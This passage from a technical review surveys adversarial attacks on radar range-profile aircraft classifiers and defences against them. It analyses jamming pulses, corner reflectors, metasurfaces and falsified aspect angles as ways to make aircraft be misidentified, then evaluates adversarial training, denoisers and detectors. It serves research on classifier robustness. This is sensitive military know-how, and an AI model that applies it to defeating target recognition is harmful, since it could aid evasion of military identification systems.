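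Pulses of that size would be obvious in a comparison with a clean profile. However, they would look like extra scattering centres, which would make them somewhat hard to distinguish from real peaks, since those appear and disappear with every small turn of the aircraft. The attack may also be easier than estimated, because a real network may depend on fewer cells than a normal distribution implies.

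### Four networks and one misread aircraft

According to Gao and colleagues, the 2022 study tested AlexNet, ResNet, DenseNet and InceptionNet, all first designed for photographs. AlexNet is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet adds residual connections. DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block, and Inception networks run filters of several widths side by side. This was a broader test than the two earlier attacks on aircraft profiles, which each used a convolutional network of the researchers' own design. It still covered only the Yak-42, the Cessna and the An-26, and only convolutional networks. None of the four reads a profile as a sequence, as the recurrent classifiers of the same aircraft do.

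Du and colleagues attacked these networks in white-box and black-box settings, with and without a chosen wrong class. In their review, Gao and colleagues say the method produces high-confidence adversarial profiles, to which the network assigns a wrong class with high probability. This matters because a radar operator may disregard answers the classifier is unsure about. They give no success rate for either setting, so the review does not show how much less effective the attack is when the attacker cannot see inside the network. They say that black-box perturbations in radar generally take too long to compute for real-time use and usually succeed less often.

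Gao and colleagues show an example in which pulses added to certain cells of an An-26 profile make the network classify it as a Cessna. This is surprising because the An-26 is more than 9 m longer and fills 25 more cells nose-on, and added pulses cannot remove that extra length. The profile may come from an angle at which the two types cover a similar stretch of range, or the network may have relied on the pattern of peaks more than on length. Scaling could also have contributed to the error, because a strong pulse in the middle of the profile would reduce the weak echoes at the ends of the aircraft towards the noise level.

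Du and colleagues do not appear to have transmitted anything. Other groups had already been using the recordings of these three aircraft, so the pulses can only have been added to the profiles on a computer. This makes it what the literature calls a digital attack, though a jammer might be able to imitate it. Gao and colleagues rate its physical feasibility as fairly good in their table, but they concluded in 2023 that the field still lacked a reliable way to produce adversarial examples physically. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues have since applied the idea to radar images in *An active jammer-based adversarial attack method against SAR automatic target recognition*.

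### The phase of an added pulse

The main difficulty in going from the computer to the air is again the phase at which the added wave arrives. Take an echo of amplitude 1 and a pulse of amplitude 0.5 in the same range cell, with a phase difference δ between them. The profile records

|1 + 0.5 · exp(jδ)| = √(1.25 + cos δ)

The value is 1.5 if the two waves arrive in step, 1.12 if they arrive a quarter of a cycle apart, and 0.5 if they arrive exactly opposed. An attacker who does not know the phase of the echo has to treat every δ as equally likely. The pulse then raises the value in 58 per cent of cases and lowers it in the rest. The attacker wanted an increase of 50 per cent but gets 6 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points.

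None of this shows up in a stored profile, which holds only magnitudes. Adding 0.5 to 1 in a file always gives 1.5, the most favourable outcome the radio signal allows. Gao and colleagues describe the 2022 pulses only by their amplitude. If Du and colleagues simply added amplitudes, their results apply to an attacker with perfect phase control in every chosen cell.

The uncertainty grows when the attack must alter several cells. With five pulses of this relative size and unknown phases, the chance that all five raise their cells is about 7 per cent. Getting within 0.1 of the intended 1.5 requires a phase error of less than about 45 degrees. The chance of this is one in four for a single cell and about one in a thousand for all five. These figures are not success rates, because a network may be misled when only some of the pulses come out as planned. They suggest, though, that the success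 rate over the air could be much lower than one computed from stored magnitudes. A fairer computer test would keep the phases of the recorded echoes and draw a random phase for each pulse.

A jammer can reduce the uncertainty by using stronger pulses or by placing pulses in empty cells. A pulse of amplitude 3 on an echo of amplitude 1 gives between 2 and 4, so it always raises the value, and a pulse in an empty cell has almost nothing to interfere with. But strong pulses are no longer small changes, and the empty cells are the background that Gao and colleagues want attacks to avoid. Cells on the aircraft are the better choice because they move with it, but there the pulse combines with an echo of unknown phase.

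### Timing and viewing angle

The phase of the pulse depends on exactly when it arrives. At 5.52 GHz one cycle lasts 0.18 nanoseconds, so a range cell of 2.5 nanoseconds spans nearly 14 cycles, and a pulse can land in the right cell with any phase. Keeping the phase error below 45 degrees would require timing the pulse to within about 0.02 nanoseconds and knowing the phase of the echo it meets.

Coarser timing errors can also spread a pulse across several range cells. In the signal model of Sun and colleagues, a reflecting point appears in the profile as a sinc function, which has a central peak with smaller ripples on either side. A pulse arriving on the boundary between two cells puts about 64 per cent of its peak amplitude into each of them and smaller amounts into cells further off. An attack computed for five separate cells would then change at least ten.

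Gao and colleagues note the method's weakness, that it ignores the target's attitude. Range profiles vary with viewing angle. The traditional theory held that a profile stays stable as long as no scattering centre crosses from one range cell to another. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2011) checked this against anechoic chamber measurements in *雷达高分辨距离像闪烁现象机理分析*, a study of speckle in range profiles. They found that even within an angular interval where no centre crossed, profiles were sometimes not very similar, and some were plainly abnormal. One sign of speckle was a false double peak, which can appear when two reflectors lie close together and their echoes arrive in opposite phase, cancelling in the middle and leaving a smaller peak on each side. A range cell that held the strongest peak in one profile could hold a dip in the next, and there is no reason to expect the classifier to be equally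 sensitive to that cell in both.

These changes happen quickly. An aircraft crossing the line of sight at 200 m/s, 100 km away, changes its viewing angle by about 0.11 degrees a second. Two reflectors 10 m apart go from reinforcing to cancelling each other over 0.08 degrees, which takes about 0.7 seconds at that rate and less than 0.03 seconds if the aircraft turns at 3 degrees a second. If a computer can run the classifier 10,000 times a second, the search with 40,000 runs takes four seconds, and the profile will have changed long before then. The attacker would therefore have to know beforehand which cells stay vulnerable over a range of angles. Gao and colleagues say that a search for such cells has to allow for changing angles, and the 2022 study does not settle whether any exist.

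### Jamming that ignores the classifier

Ordinary repeater jamming does not need this precision. In interrupted-sampling repeater jamming, the jammer sends back slices of the radar's own waveform. Pulse compression turns these slices into sharp peaks, as it would a real echo, and false targets appear in the profile. The jammer does not need the target's profile, nor does it need to know which classifier the radar uses or whether it uses one. The same jamming would trouble a correlation matcher, a neural network or a human operator.

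This jamming works without knowledge of the classifier because it uses far more energy than the five pulses of 0.15 estimated above. Researchers state its strength as a signal-to-jamming ratio in decibels, which compares the energy of the target's echo with that of the jamming. At −10 dB the jamming has ten times the energy of the echo, and scaling the mixture to a fixed energy shrinks the target's own values to about 30 per cent of what they were. The five pulses have about a ninetieth of the jamming's energy.

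Repeater jamming also has regular statistics because the jammer makes its signals by modulating the radar's transmitted waveform, as Yunfei Zhao and colleagues point out. An aircraft's profile depends on its shape and angle and is much less regular. They built *JointHRRP-Net* around this difference.

### Accuracy under repeater jamming

In Sun and colleagues' method, the receiver deletes the strongly jammed parts of the echo before the network receives the profile. The radar's pulse is a chirp, whose frequency rises steadily, so deleting parts of the echo in time also deletes parts of the frequency band. The regular gaps produce ghost copies of the profile on either side of the true one. If half the band survives in evenly spaced pieces, the nearest ghosts have about 64 per cent of the true profile's amplitude. Sun and colleagues obtain their point spread function by making the same cuts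 in the computed echo of a single ideal point, and they give it to the network alongside the aircraft's profile.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 22,806 simulated echoes from six military aircraft and 5,661 profiles of five civil types, including the Airbus A320 and the very similar A319. They used 21 settings, one without jamming and 20 with different sampling and retransmission timing. Fifteen supplied the training data and the ordinary test data, and the other six appeared only in a separate test. They describe the settings by timing, not by signal-to-jamming ratio. In their scheme, the amount of the band that survives the cuts matters more than the strength of the jamming.

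Zhao and colleagues (2026) added four types of jamming, one to four at a time, and noise to stored profiles of twelve simulated aircraft and three measured ones. Their network learns to split the mixture into a target part and a jamming part, and it classifies each separately rather than discarding the jamming. They trained it with the clean version of both parts.

| Study | Aircraft | Jamming | Accuracy |
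|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | six simulated | timings used in training | 97.2% |
| | six simulated | timings held out | 84.3% |
| | five measured | timings used in training | 97.3% |
| | five measured | timings held out | 89.0% |
| *JointHRRP-Net* | twelve simulated | −10 dB | about 90% |
| | twelve simulated | −10 dB, with noise also at −10 dB | about 76% |
| | three measured | −15 to −5 dB, with noise at −10 to −5 dB | 96.3% |

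Zhao and colleagues got their best result on the measured aircraft in the last row, despite heavier jamming overall, mostly because there were only three aircraft to tell apart. An older convolutional network with an attention mechanism reached 95.4 per cent on the same three, about one point less. On the twelve simulated aircraft, over the full range of conditions, the older network reached 82.4 per cent and JointHRRP-Net 94.0 per cent. JointHRRP-Net's accuracy on the twelve fell to 89.4 per cent without the separation step, and to 83.4 per cent with separation but without the part of the network that relates distant range cells to each other. Much of its resistance to jamming therefore seems to come from using the profile as a whole.

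The most important results from Sun and colleagues are for the held-out timings. The six held-out settings came from the same grid as the fifteen used in training and involved the same kind of jamming, yet the error rate on the simulated aircraft rose from 2.8 to 15.7 per cent. Five networks from earlier studies did worse, with accuracies between 64.7 and 74.8 per cent on the same settings. Removing the ideal-point echo lowered accuracy on the held-out timings by about 3.7 points for both sets of aircraft, but by less than a point on the timings seen in training.

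Both groups computed their jamming rather than transmitting it at a working radar. Sun and colleagues added it to radar echoes before pulse compression, which is closer to what happens in a receiver than adding it to finished range profiles, as Zhao and colleagues did.

### Ordinary jamming as training for optimised pulses

Neither group tested its network against pulses that an attacker had fitted to it, but there is some reason to hope the networks would withstand them. A network that correctly classifies nine in ten aircraft despite jamming with ten times the energy of the echo might not be much disturbed by five pulses with a ninetieth of that energy. JointHRRP-Net in particular learns to separate additive peaks from a profile, and a jammer's pulses are also additive peaks.

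The case against seems stronger. The separation works because ordinary jamming is regular and target echoes are not. Pulses that an evolutionary search has placed to look like extra scattering centres lack this regularity, so the network might well assign them to the target. Sun and colleagues' results support this, since changing the timing alone multiplied errors by four to six. A pattern chosen to exploit the network departs further from the training data than a new sampling period does.

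Training on jamming also differs from adversarial training in what it optimises. It lowers the average loss over randomly drawn disturbances, whereas adversarial training aims to lower the loss under the worst disturbance an attacker could find, which a random draw will almost never hit. The available evidence on transfer between the two comes from radar images and covers only the benefit of adversarial training against noise. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which adversarial training also improved recognition under random noise and phase noise. That does not show that training on noise or jamming protects against adversarial perturbations.

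Recognising the jamming does not guarantee protection either, because an attacker can mislead that step as well. *Radar jamming waveform optimization method based on self adaption* attacks networks that identify the type of jamming a radar is receiving. It computes the smallest change to the jamming waveform that makes the network identify the wrong type while preserving the jamming's original effect. The method was tested in simulation on ResNet, VGG and AlexNet. JointHRRP-Net's separation is a different task, but it also relies on what a neural network has learned about jamming.

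Rejecting unfamiliar profiles might catch some optimised pulses. Zhao and colleagues trained their network on nine of their aircraft and treated the other three as unknown. Under the same jamming, the network's scores ranked a known aircraft above an unknown one about 90 per cent of the time. But an attacker who wants an An-26 taken for a Cessna tries to produce a familiar profile, and Gao and colleagues describe the 2022 attack as doing so with high confidence.

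Testing this directly would take little work, since it only requires running the evolutionary search against a network already trained on repeater jamming, with random phases for the pulses. Shen and colleagues ran a comparable test with whole-profile perturbations, but nobody appears to have tested a network trained to recognize targets despite jamming.

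## Changing what the target reflects: shape, added reflectors and viewing angle

A jammer has to imitate an echo, so it must time its pulses to a small fraction of a nanosecond. A reflector fixed to the fuselage needs no such timing, because it returns the radar's own pulse as it arrives. Its echo also weakens with distance at the same rate as the rest of the aircraft's, so its share of the profile is the same at 50 km as at 100 km. Aspect angle remains a problem, because the reflector's echo combines with the others in its range cell, and the way they combine changes as the target turns.

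### Absorbers, reshaping, reflectors and controllable surfaces

The value in a range cell is the magnitude of a sum of echoes, each with its own strength and phase. Any modification to the target's surface changes the strength or phase of an echo or adds a new one.

An absorbing coating weakens the echo from a scattering centre, but it can increase the value in the cell. Suppose a cell holds two echoes of amplitude 1, and a coating absorbs 90 per cent of the power of one of them, leaving 32 per cent of its amplitude. The cell's value falls from 2 to 1.32 if the echoes arrive in phase, but rises from 0 to 0.68 if they arrive exactly out of phase. Because their relative phase changes with viewing angle, the same coating can lower the value at one angle and raise it at another nearby.

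Reshaping moves a scattering centre or turns its echo in another direction. Flat surfaces are very sensitive to direction. Gao and colleagues give the attributed scattering centre model, which describes how the echo of a simple structure varies with frequency and angle. For a flat surface of length L facing the direction φ₀, it includes the factor

sinc( 2πL sin(φ − φ₀) / λ ),  where sinc(u) = sin(u)/u

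At a wavelength of 3 cm, the echo from a flat panel 1 m wide falls to zero when the radar is 0.86 degrees away from the direction the panel faces. Tilting the panel by one degree can therefore remove a strong peak from the range profile at one viewing angle and add one at another.

A corner reflector, made of three plates at right angles, reflects a wave back toward its source over a wide range of directions, about 90 degrees in azimuth according to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*. It adds an echo to the target's return, but only in range cells where there is something to fix it to. On an An-26 seen nose-on, 193 of the profile's 256 cells are empty, so a reflector can't change them, whereas an FGSM perturbation changes all of them.

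A controllable surface, or metasurface, is a thin panel of small elements whose reflection changes under an electric signal. Switching the elements during the pulse shifts the frequency of the reflected wave. Because the radar's pulse is a chirp, pulse compression turns this shift into a shift in range. For a pulse lasting 5 microseconds, a shift of 0.2 MHz moves the peak by one range cell. A panel can place peaks in cells where the target has no surface.

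### How far a target can turn

Take two scattering centres a distance d apart across the line of sight. When the target turns by a small angle δ, one of them comes closer to the radar than the other by dδ, and the difference between their two-way paths changes by 2dδ. Their interference reverses when this reaches half a wavelength:

δ = λ / (4d)

For d = 10 m and λ = 3 cm, this gives 0.00075 radians, or about 0.04 degrees. One of the two moves a full range cell relative to the other when dδ equals the cell width ΔR. For 0.375 m cells, that takes 0.0375 radians, or about 2 degrees.

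The two angles differ by a factor of 4ΔR/λ, which is 50 here for any distance d. The interference between the two scattering centres therefore reverses about 50 times by the time the turn moves one of them into the next cell. An aircraft crossing 100 km away at 200 m/s turns by 0.11 degrees a second relative to the radar, so the interference reverses about every 0.4 seconds and a scattering centre moves by one cell in about 19 seconds.

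A fixed perturbation that works by cancelling an echo is therefore effective only very briefly. Placing the reflector close to the scattering centre helps. At 10 cm apart, the interference reverses only after the viewing angle changes by 4.3 degrees. But removing 90 per cent of an echo needs a phase error below about 6 degrees, and even at 10 cm the error stays that small for only 0.14 degrees either way. A controllable surface could keep adjusting its phase, but to hold it within 45 degrees against a scattering centre 10 m away, it would have to track the target's angle to about 0.01 degrees. A wing that flexed by a few millimetres would also make the calculated phase wrong.

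A reflector strong enough to dominate its cell does not depend on phase in this way, but it still moves along the profile as the aircraft turns, at a rate that depends on its position. Seen nose-on, a reflector 10 m to the side of the aircraft's centre moves one cell in about 2 degrees. One 10 m ahead of the centre takes about 16 degrees, because a small turn barely changes its distance from the radar. Near nose-on, a reflector on the fuselage therefore makes a much steadier perturbation than one on a wingtip.

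A reflector's range cell changes as the target turns through larger angles. A reflector on the nose of a Yak-42 lies about 48 cells ahead of the aircraft's middle when viewed nose-on, 34 cells ahead at 45 degrees, and level with it from the side. The universal perturbation that Huang and colleagues computed in 2020 has a fixed value in each range cell, so it does not correspond to any single object carried by a turning target. *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, 2018) described a related problem with gradient-based perturbations, which spread small changes across the whole radar response and may not match any one physical feature that somebody could add to a target, such as a bolt, a groove or an antenna.

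Someone choosing a fixed object would have to search over its placement Θ directly:

maximise over Θ the average over views n of L( f(|sₙ + pₙ(Θ)|), y )

Here sₙ is the target's profile at view n with its phases intact, and pₙ(Θ) is the object's echo from that view. The search would favour placements that are partly effective at many angles over those that work perfectly at one.

### Simulated reflectors, on radar images only

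Nobody appears to have tested a reflector, a coating or a change of shape against a range-profile classifier, even in simulation. The published tests of such changes use radar images. In the closest of these, Lemeire and colleagues simulated corner reflectors with 30 cm plates on and around the ten MSTAR vehicles, and optimised the reflectors' positions and orientations over images taken about 10 degrees apart. They assumed the attacker knew the network and the radar's specifications but not the radar's viewing direction.

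The network classified 99.6 per cent of the clean test images correctly. With four reflectors facing 90 degrees apart, it misclassified on average 69.1 per cent of the images it had got right. Four reflectors placed at random, still covering the full circle, misled it only 7.4 per cent of the time, so most of the effect comes from the placement rather than from simply adding bright points. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2 per cent and three lowered it to 40.7 per cent. When the optimisation used only views 90 degrees apart, the rate fell to 37.0 per cent, which suggests that an attacker needs to know the target's appearance from many directions. Reflectors optimised on this network also misled another network, AlexNet, 76.9 per cent of the time.

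The strength of the simulated reflectors is partly an assumption. MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so Lemeire and colleagues set each reflector's peak brightness to half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles. A weaker reflector on a real vehicle would presumably have less effect.

It is unclear whether the result would hold for range profiles. In an image with 0.3 m pixels, a reflector beside a vehicle has its own pixels, but in a profile it shares a cell with every part of the vehicle at the same distance and interferes with all of them. However, a tank that covers roughly 270 pixels of an image fills only about 19 profile cells of 0.375 m, so one reflector changes a larger share of a profile. A test would also need more finely spaced views than MSTAR provides. MSTAR has at most 423 images of a vehicle per circle at one elevation, or one every 0.85 degrees. At its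 wavelength, the interference between two parts 3 m apart switches between constructive and destructive five or six times in that interval.

*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) also tested changes to the target's own material, altering the reflection and scattering coefficients of a simulated target so that it looked more like its background in the resulting image. It used the ray-tracing simulator RaySAR. Lemeire and colleagues remark that another attack built on RaySAR needs material data that are scarce.

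In their 2023 review, Gao and colleagues listed the problems that remain in physically realising radar perturbations. An attacker has to make the perturbation work at different radar resolutions and relate changes in the data to the way real objects scatter radio waves. The reviewers suggest restricting perturbations to the echoes of known structures, such as two- and three-plate corners, and adding these to the target's echo with metamaterials or a jammer. They also note that earlier attacks on images using such structures worked from a single static image and did not model how the perturbation changes as the target moves.

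*SAIPAS* has since addressed changing viewing angles for images, in simulation. Otherwise, much the same gap remains between altering a data file and altering the target itself. In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024) called the existing attacks "pseudo-physical" because they apply scattering models to finished images and leave out image formation. A year later, Lemeire and colleagues still knew of no physical demonstration of an attack against a synthetic aperture radar. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reviews attacks that use reflective and absorbing objects against the radars of autonomous vehicles, but these attacks aim to change what the radar detects and do not involve range profiles.

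### Controllable surfaces measured on range profiles

In *Radar Target Complex High-Resolution Range Profile Modulation by External Time Coding Metasurface*, Yu, Guan and colleagues (2024) altered a target's range profile with a controllable panel separate from the target, both in simulation and in experiments. The panel produced a false echo shifted into the same range cell as one of the target's own, and they controlled its phase so that the two echoes reinforced or weakened each other. Digital attacks assume this kind of control over single cells, including the ability to lower a value. The abstract says the altered profiles pose "challenges to target recognition", but it reports no test of a recogniser.

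Guo, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Radar Target HRRP Imitation Based on Nonperiodic Time-Coding Digital Metasurface*, switched a panel in an irregular sequence to reproduce a whole pattern of peaks. In simulation and experiment, the cosine similarity between the real and imitated peaks was above 90 per cent, where 100 per cent means identical shape. However, even unrelated profiles have a high cosine similarity because magnitudes are never negative. Two independent profiles, each with many interfering echoes in every cell, would have a similarity of about 79 per cent on average, though the baseline for peaks alone may be different. For a classifier, it would be more useful to compare the imitation with the profiles of other targets.

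Both experiments aim to produce a chosen profile. An adversarial perturbation could require less, since it only has to change the echo enough to cross a decision boundary. The panel would still need to reflect the right echo toward the radar, whose direction may be unknown. *Metasurface-Enabled Superheterodyne Transmitter for Arbitrary-Order Modulation with Spatially Isotropic Symbol Distribution* (2024) lists two main obstacles to imitating Doppler signatures with such panels, which are that the radar's position is unknown and that the imitation looks different from different places.

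### Classifiers that receive the aspect angle

Viewing angle complicates classification as well as attacks. Brient and colleagues (2026) argue that range-profile classifiers should receive the angle as an input. They used 128-cell vehicle profiles computed from MSTAR, 185,000 measured profiles of 100 ships, and about 600,000 profiles of 93 ships between 12 and 400 m long. They define the aspect angle as the target's heading minus its bearing from the radar.

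The network received the angle in three ways. The simplest appended it to the network's intermediate values as an extra channel. The other two used the angle to rescale and shift those values, either directly or after normalising them. During training, the angle also included random errors of about 2 degrees, so that the network would not memorise exact angles.

A radar does not measure a ship's heading, so a Kalman filter estimated it by smoothing successive positions into a track and taking the direction of motion as the heading. The median error was below 3 degrees according to the results section, but 5 degrees according to the abstract. In the worst tenth of cases the error was 11 to 12 degrees. The table gives accuracies for the method that normalises first, with a residual network in the single-profile rows and a Transformer in the sequence rows.

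| Data | Without angle | With true angle | With estimated angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, single profile | 89.5% | 95.2% | not tested |
| 100 ships, single profile | 64.3% | 69.4% | 66.6 to 67.7% |
| 93 ships, single profile | 73.6% | 79.0% | 75.9 to 77.0% |
| 100 ships, sequence | 65.3% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| 93 ships, sequence | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.2% |

For single profiles, using an estimated angle keeps roughly half of the gain. The 30-point jump on sequences of the 100 ships is suspiciously large, possibly because the angle itself helps identify some of them. The results for the 93 ships are more reliable because their angles are covered more evenly. However, the profiles in those sequences were not contiguous in time, so the sequences probably contained more varied views than a radar would get along a real track.

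### Whether the angle makes a classifier harder to mislead

Brient and colleagues did not attack their networks, and nobody else appears to have compared how networks with and without the viewing angle perform under attack. What follows is therefore inference, apart from one older experiment.

Giving the classifier the viewing angle should help it resist changes that imply the wrong size. A 100 m ship seen 60 degrees off its bow covers about 50 m of range, ignoring its width, and so does a 50 m ship seen bow-on. A network that receives the angle can tell them apart. To make the 100 m ship pass for the 50 m one, an attacker would then have to shorten the part of the profile that the ship fills, for example by absorbing the echoes from its ends, which is a much larger change than adjusting a few peaks.

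Giving the network the viewing angle should help less against changes that resemble ordinary speckle. An error of 3 degrees in that angle shifts two scattering centres 10 m apart by 1.4 range cells relative to each other, and at a wavelength of 3 cm their interference switches between constructive and destructive about 70 times over those 3 degrees. With an angle known this roughly, the network can predict which cells the target should occupy but not which of them should be bright in a particular profile, so a perturbation that looks like ordinary fluctuation would remain plausible.

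The older experiment, by Goodwin and colleagues in 2018, supports the same conclusion. They trained a network to classify simulated radar images of four shapes, including cones and cylinders, and a second version to estimate the target's orientation as well. The smallest perturbation that changed the answer, as a fraction of the size of the image, averaged 0.0201 for the first network and 0.0209 for the second, a difference within the spread between runs. Adversarial training combined with a penalty that kept similar targets close together in the network gave 0.0224, also with a wide spread. The second version estimated the angle from the image, whereas Brient and colleagues supply it separately, so the two designs could respond differently to an attack.

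Supplying the angle from outside also gives an attacker something else to falsify. The estimate assumes that a ship points where it is going, but a ship making 5 m/s through the water with a current of 1 m/s across its path moves about 11 degrees away from its heading. In the 2026 study, the positions came from AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their own location, and a crew that wanted its ship misidentified could broadcast false positions or none. A radar could track the ship instead, but less precisely. The networks tolerated errors of a few degrees, but Brient and colleagues did not test deliberate errors of 45 or 90 degrees. If a network has learned that certain ships appear only at certain angles, a false angle might change its classification even when the profile is unaltered.

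## Hardening range-profile classifiers

Brient and colleagues supplied the aspect angle to raise accuracy, so any protection it gave against deliberate changes would be a side effect. Defences designed to stop such changes came late to range profiles. In July 2023, four years after the first attack, Gao and colleagues knew of none. They suggested borrowing from speech recognition, because range profiles and sound recordings are both one-dimensional signals. Some speech recognisers disturb or compress the audio before classifying it, and a radar could similarly disrupt or rebuild the range cells that an attacker has altered.

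Two defences have appeared since the review. *A Contrastive-Based Adversarial Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* came out three weeks later and changes only the network's training. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues published a defence that also cleans the input and checks the output.

### Moving the classes apart

A classifier turns each profile into a list of numbers, its features, and draws the boundaries between classes in the space of those features. A perturbation succeeds when it pushes the features across a boundary. The 2023 method therefore adds to adversarial training a term that acts on the features directly, the N-pair loss. In its usual form, the loss for a profile with features h is

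ℓ = log( 1 + Σⱼ exp(h·hⱼ⁻ − h·h⁺) )

Here h⁺ holds the features of another profile of the same class, each hⱼ⁻ holds the features of a profile from one of the other classes, and the dot product measures similarity. With three aircraft, the sum has two terms. If an An-26 profile has a similarity of 2 to another An-26 profile and of 1 to both the Yak-42 and the Cessna profiles, the loss is log(1 + 2e⁻¹), or 0.55. If training raises the similarity between the An-26 profiles to 4 and lowers the other two to 0, the loss falls to 0.04.

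Simpler contrastive losses compare a profile with one other class at a time, which can leave a class far from one neighbour and close to another. The N-pair loss pushes each profile away from all the other classes at once, which is presumably what the abstract means by "balances the feature space". An imbalance helps an attacker because an untargeted attack only has to reach the nearest boundary. If the An-26's features lie 1 unit from the boundary with the Cessna and 3 units from the boundary with the Yak-42, the larger distance gives no extra protection against such an attack. Moving both boundaries to 2 units would double the change the attacker needs.

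Distance between features protects a classifier only if small changes to the profile do not move the features too far. If a small change can move the features by up to K times its own size, a profile whose features lie a distance m from the boundary is safe from changes smaller than m/K, so training that doubles both m and K does not make the profile any safer. The perturbed profiles in the training set should hold K down, because the network has to keep their features near those of their own class. The abstract describes the effect as a smoother decision boundary.

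Gao and colleagues describe two contrastive defences for radar images that made networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. They attribute the drop in accuracy to training that made too little use of the class labels. The N-pair loss, in its usual form, needs the labels to choose its pairs, so it may avoid some of that drop.

The 2023 abstract claims better protection than traditional adversarial training but does not quantify the improvement. The nearest available figure comes from radio communications. *Design method for signal modulation recognition oriented to adversarial robustness* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also aimed to increase the distance to the decision boundary, in networks that identify how a radio signal carries its data. The method improved robustness over ordinary adversarial training by 7.07 per cent on average across three attacks, and lowered clean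 accuracy by 1.61 per cent. It also enlarged the training set by mixing signals, so the increased distance accounts for only part of the gain.

### Three stages in sequence

Shen and colleagues wanted a defence light enough for real-time use. They attacked a small convolutional network with FGSM, PGD and transferred perturbations, then defended it with a combination of fast adversarial training, a denoising autoencoder and an anomaly detector.

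Fast adversarial training replaces the many-step attack inside the training loop with a single-step attack, so each update needs about two gradient calculations instead of the 21 needed with a 20-step attack. However, Wu and Liu (2024), who work on images, report that single-step training gives much less robustness than multi-step training and is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack and little else.

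A classifier trained against FGSM can have excellent accuracy against FGSM while its accuracy against PGD collapses. FGSM's single step relies on the loss rising all the way to the edge of the perturbation budget, but training can produce a network whose loss peaks partway and falls before the edge. FGSM then jumps over the peak, while PGD's smaller steps can land on it. Including PGD in the 2026 test is therefore important, because FGSM alone could not have revealed the problem.

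The second component works on the input. An autoencoder compresses a profile into a short code and rebuilds it. To make a denoising version D, the designer feeds it spoiled profiles and trains it to return the clean ones:

minimise over D the average of ‖D(x + η) − x‖²

In *A Method of HRRP Reconstruction and Recognition*, Yin, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used stacked networks of this kind to cope with ordinary noise and missing data in aircraft range profiles.

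Most of an FGSM perturbation on an An-26 range profile falls in empty range cells, which an autoencoder can learn to restore. The cells containing the aircraft are harder to restore because their peaks rise and fall with every slight turn, even without an attack. Smoothing these peaks removes detail that the classifier needs, and Gao and colleagues note that defences which clean the input also affect the recognition of clean data. The few pulses that Du and colleagues added in 2022 would probably survive the autoencoder, since they look like extra scattering centres.

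The anomaly detector checks whether the network's response to a profile resembles its responses to clean ones. Shen and colleagues' abstract does not say which measure they used. A common one, which Gao and colleagues list among several, is the Mahalanobis distance between the features h and the average features μ of the predicted class, adjusted for the spread Σ of that class:

s = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

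The detector rejects the profile if s exceeds a threshold τ. Gao and colleagues report that detection on radar images gets worse as the perturbation gets smaller. Adversarial training works best against small perturbations, so it makes sense to combine it with detection. Detectors can score well on ordinary tests. In *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2024) first looked for altered radar images by their frequency content, then passed the remaining images to two classifiers, only one of which was adversarially trained. They detected at least 95.73 per cent of the altered images.

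A detector does not identify the target, though. If it rejects an An-26, the aircraft remains unidentified, so a crew that only wants to avoid identification still succeeds. Detectors also have trouble distinguishing an attack from an aircraft type missing from the training data, which Gao and colleagues list as an open problem. A network trained on three types would encounter unfamiliar aircraft constantly.

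### What the 9.2 per cent measures

Shen and colleagues tested the cascade on 6,000 measured samples from three types of air target. It reduced the attack success rate to 9.2 per cent, lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and increased the time per classification by less than 20 per cent. Adversarial training does not add to that time, so the autoencoder and the detector together must be small even compared with a small classifier.

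The abstract gives neither the attack success rate without the defence nor the perturbation budget, and both are needed to judge the 9.2 per cent figure. The cascade cut successful attacks about tenfold if 90 per cent succeeded without it, but only about threefold if 30 per cent did.

The perturbation budget probably matters more. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) reports that the same defence, on the same MSTAR images, achieved accuracy above 90 per cent against weak perturbations and above 60 per cent against stronger ones. A 9.2 per cent attack success rate could therefore reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and plotting attack success against budget would show which.

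It is also unclear how the single figure combines three attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting the most effective attack on each example. If FGSM, PGD and the transferred perturbations each misled the cascade on 9.2 per cent of profiles, an attacker who could choose among them would succeed on 9.2 to 27.6 per cent, depending on how much the three sets of profiles overlapped.

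The measured attack success rate and clean accuracy also depend on how rejected profiles are counted. Suppose that out of 100 perturbed profiles the cascade misclassifies 9, rejects 30 and classifies 61 correctly. If a rejection counts as a failed attack, the success rate is 9 per cent, although the radar has identified only 61 targets. Similarly, clean accuracy looks better if clean profiles that the detector rejects by mistake are left out.

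### An attacker who knows the defence

The main objection to claims of this kind is that the attacks were designed for an undefended network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls an attack adaptive if the attacker constructs it after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and staying within the agreed perturbation limits. *AuxBlocks* (2019) contrasts this attacker with a static one, who knows everything about the classifier but does not know it is defended.

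*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and treats an attacker unaware of the defence as the bare minimum test. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that some defences fail even this test. Others pass it through gradient masking, which distorts the gradients that FGSM and PGD depend on. The adversarial examples still exist, and a better search can find them.

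Denoisers are vulnerable to an adaptive attacker because the attacker can treat the denoiser and the classifier as one network. Suppose an autoencoder sets the 193 empty cells of a nose-on An-26 profile to zero, and the loss is equally sensitive to all 256 cells. An attacker with a fixed amount of energy who ignores the autoencoder spreads it over the whole profile, and a quarter of the effect the attack would have had on the undefended classifier's loss survives. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder puts all the energy into the other 63 cells and achieves half of that undefended effect. The autoencoder still helps, but a test with only the first attacker would show half the effect that an adaptive attacker can achieve.

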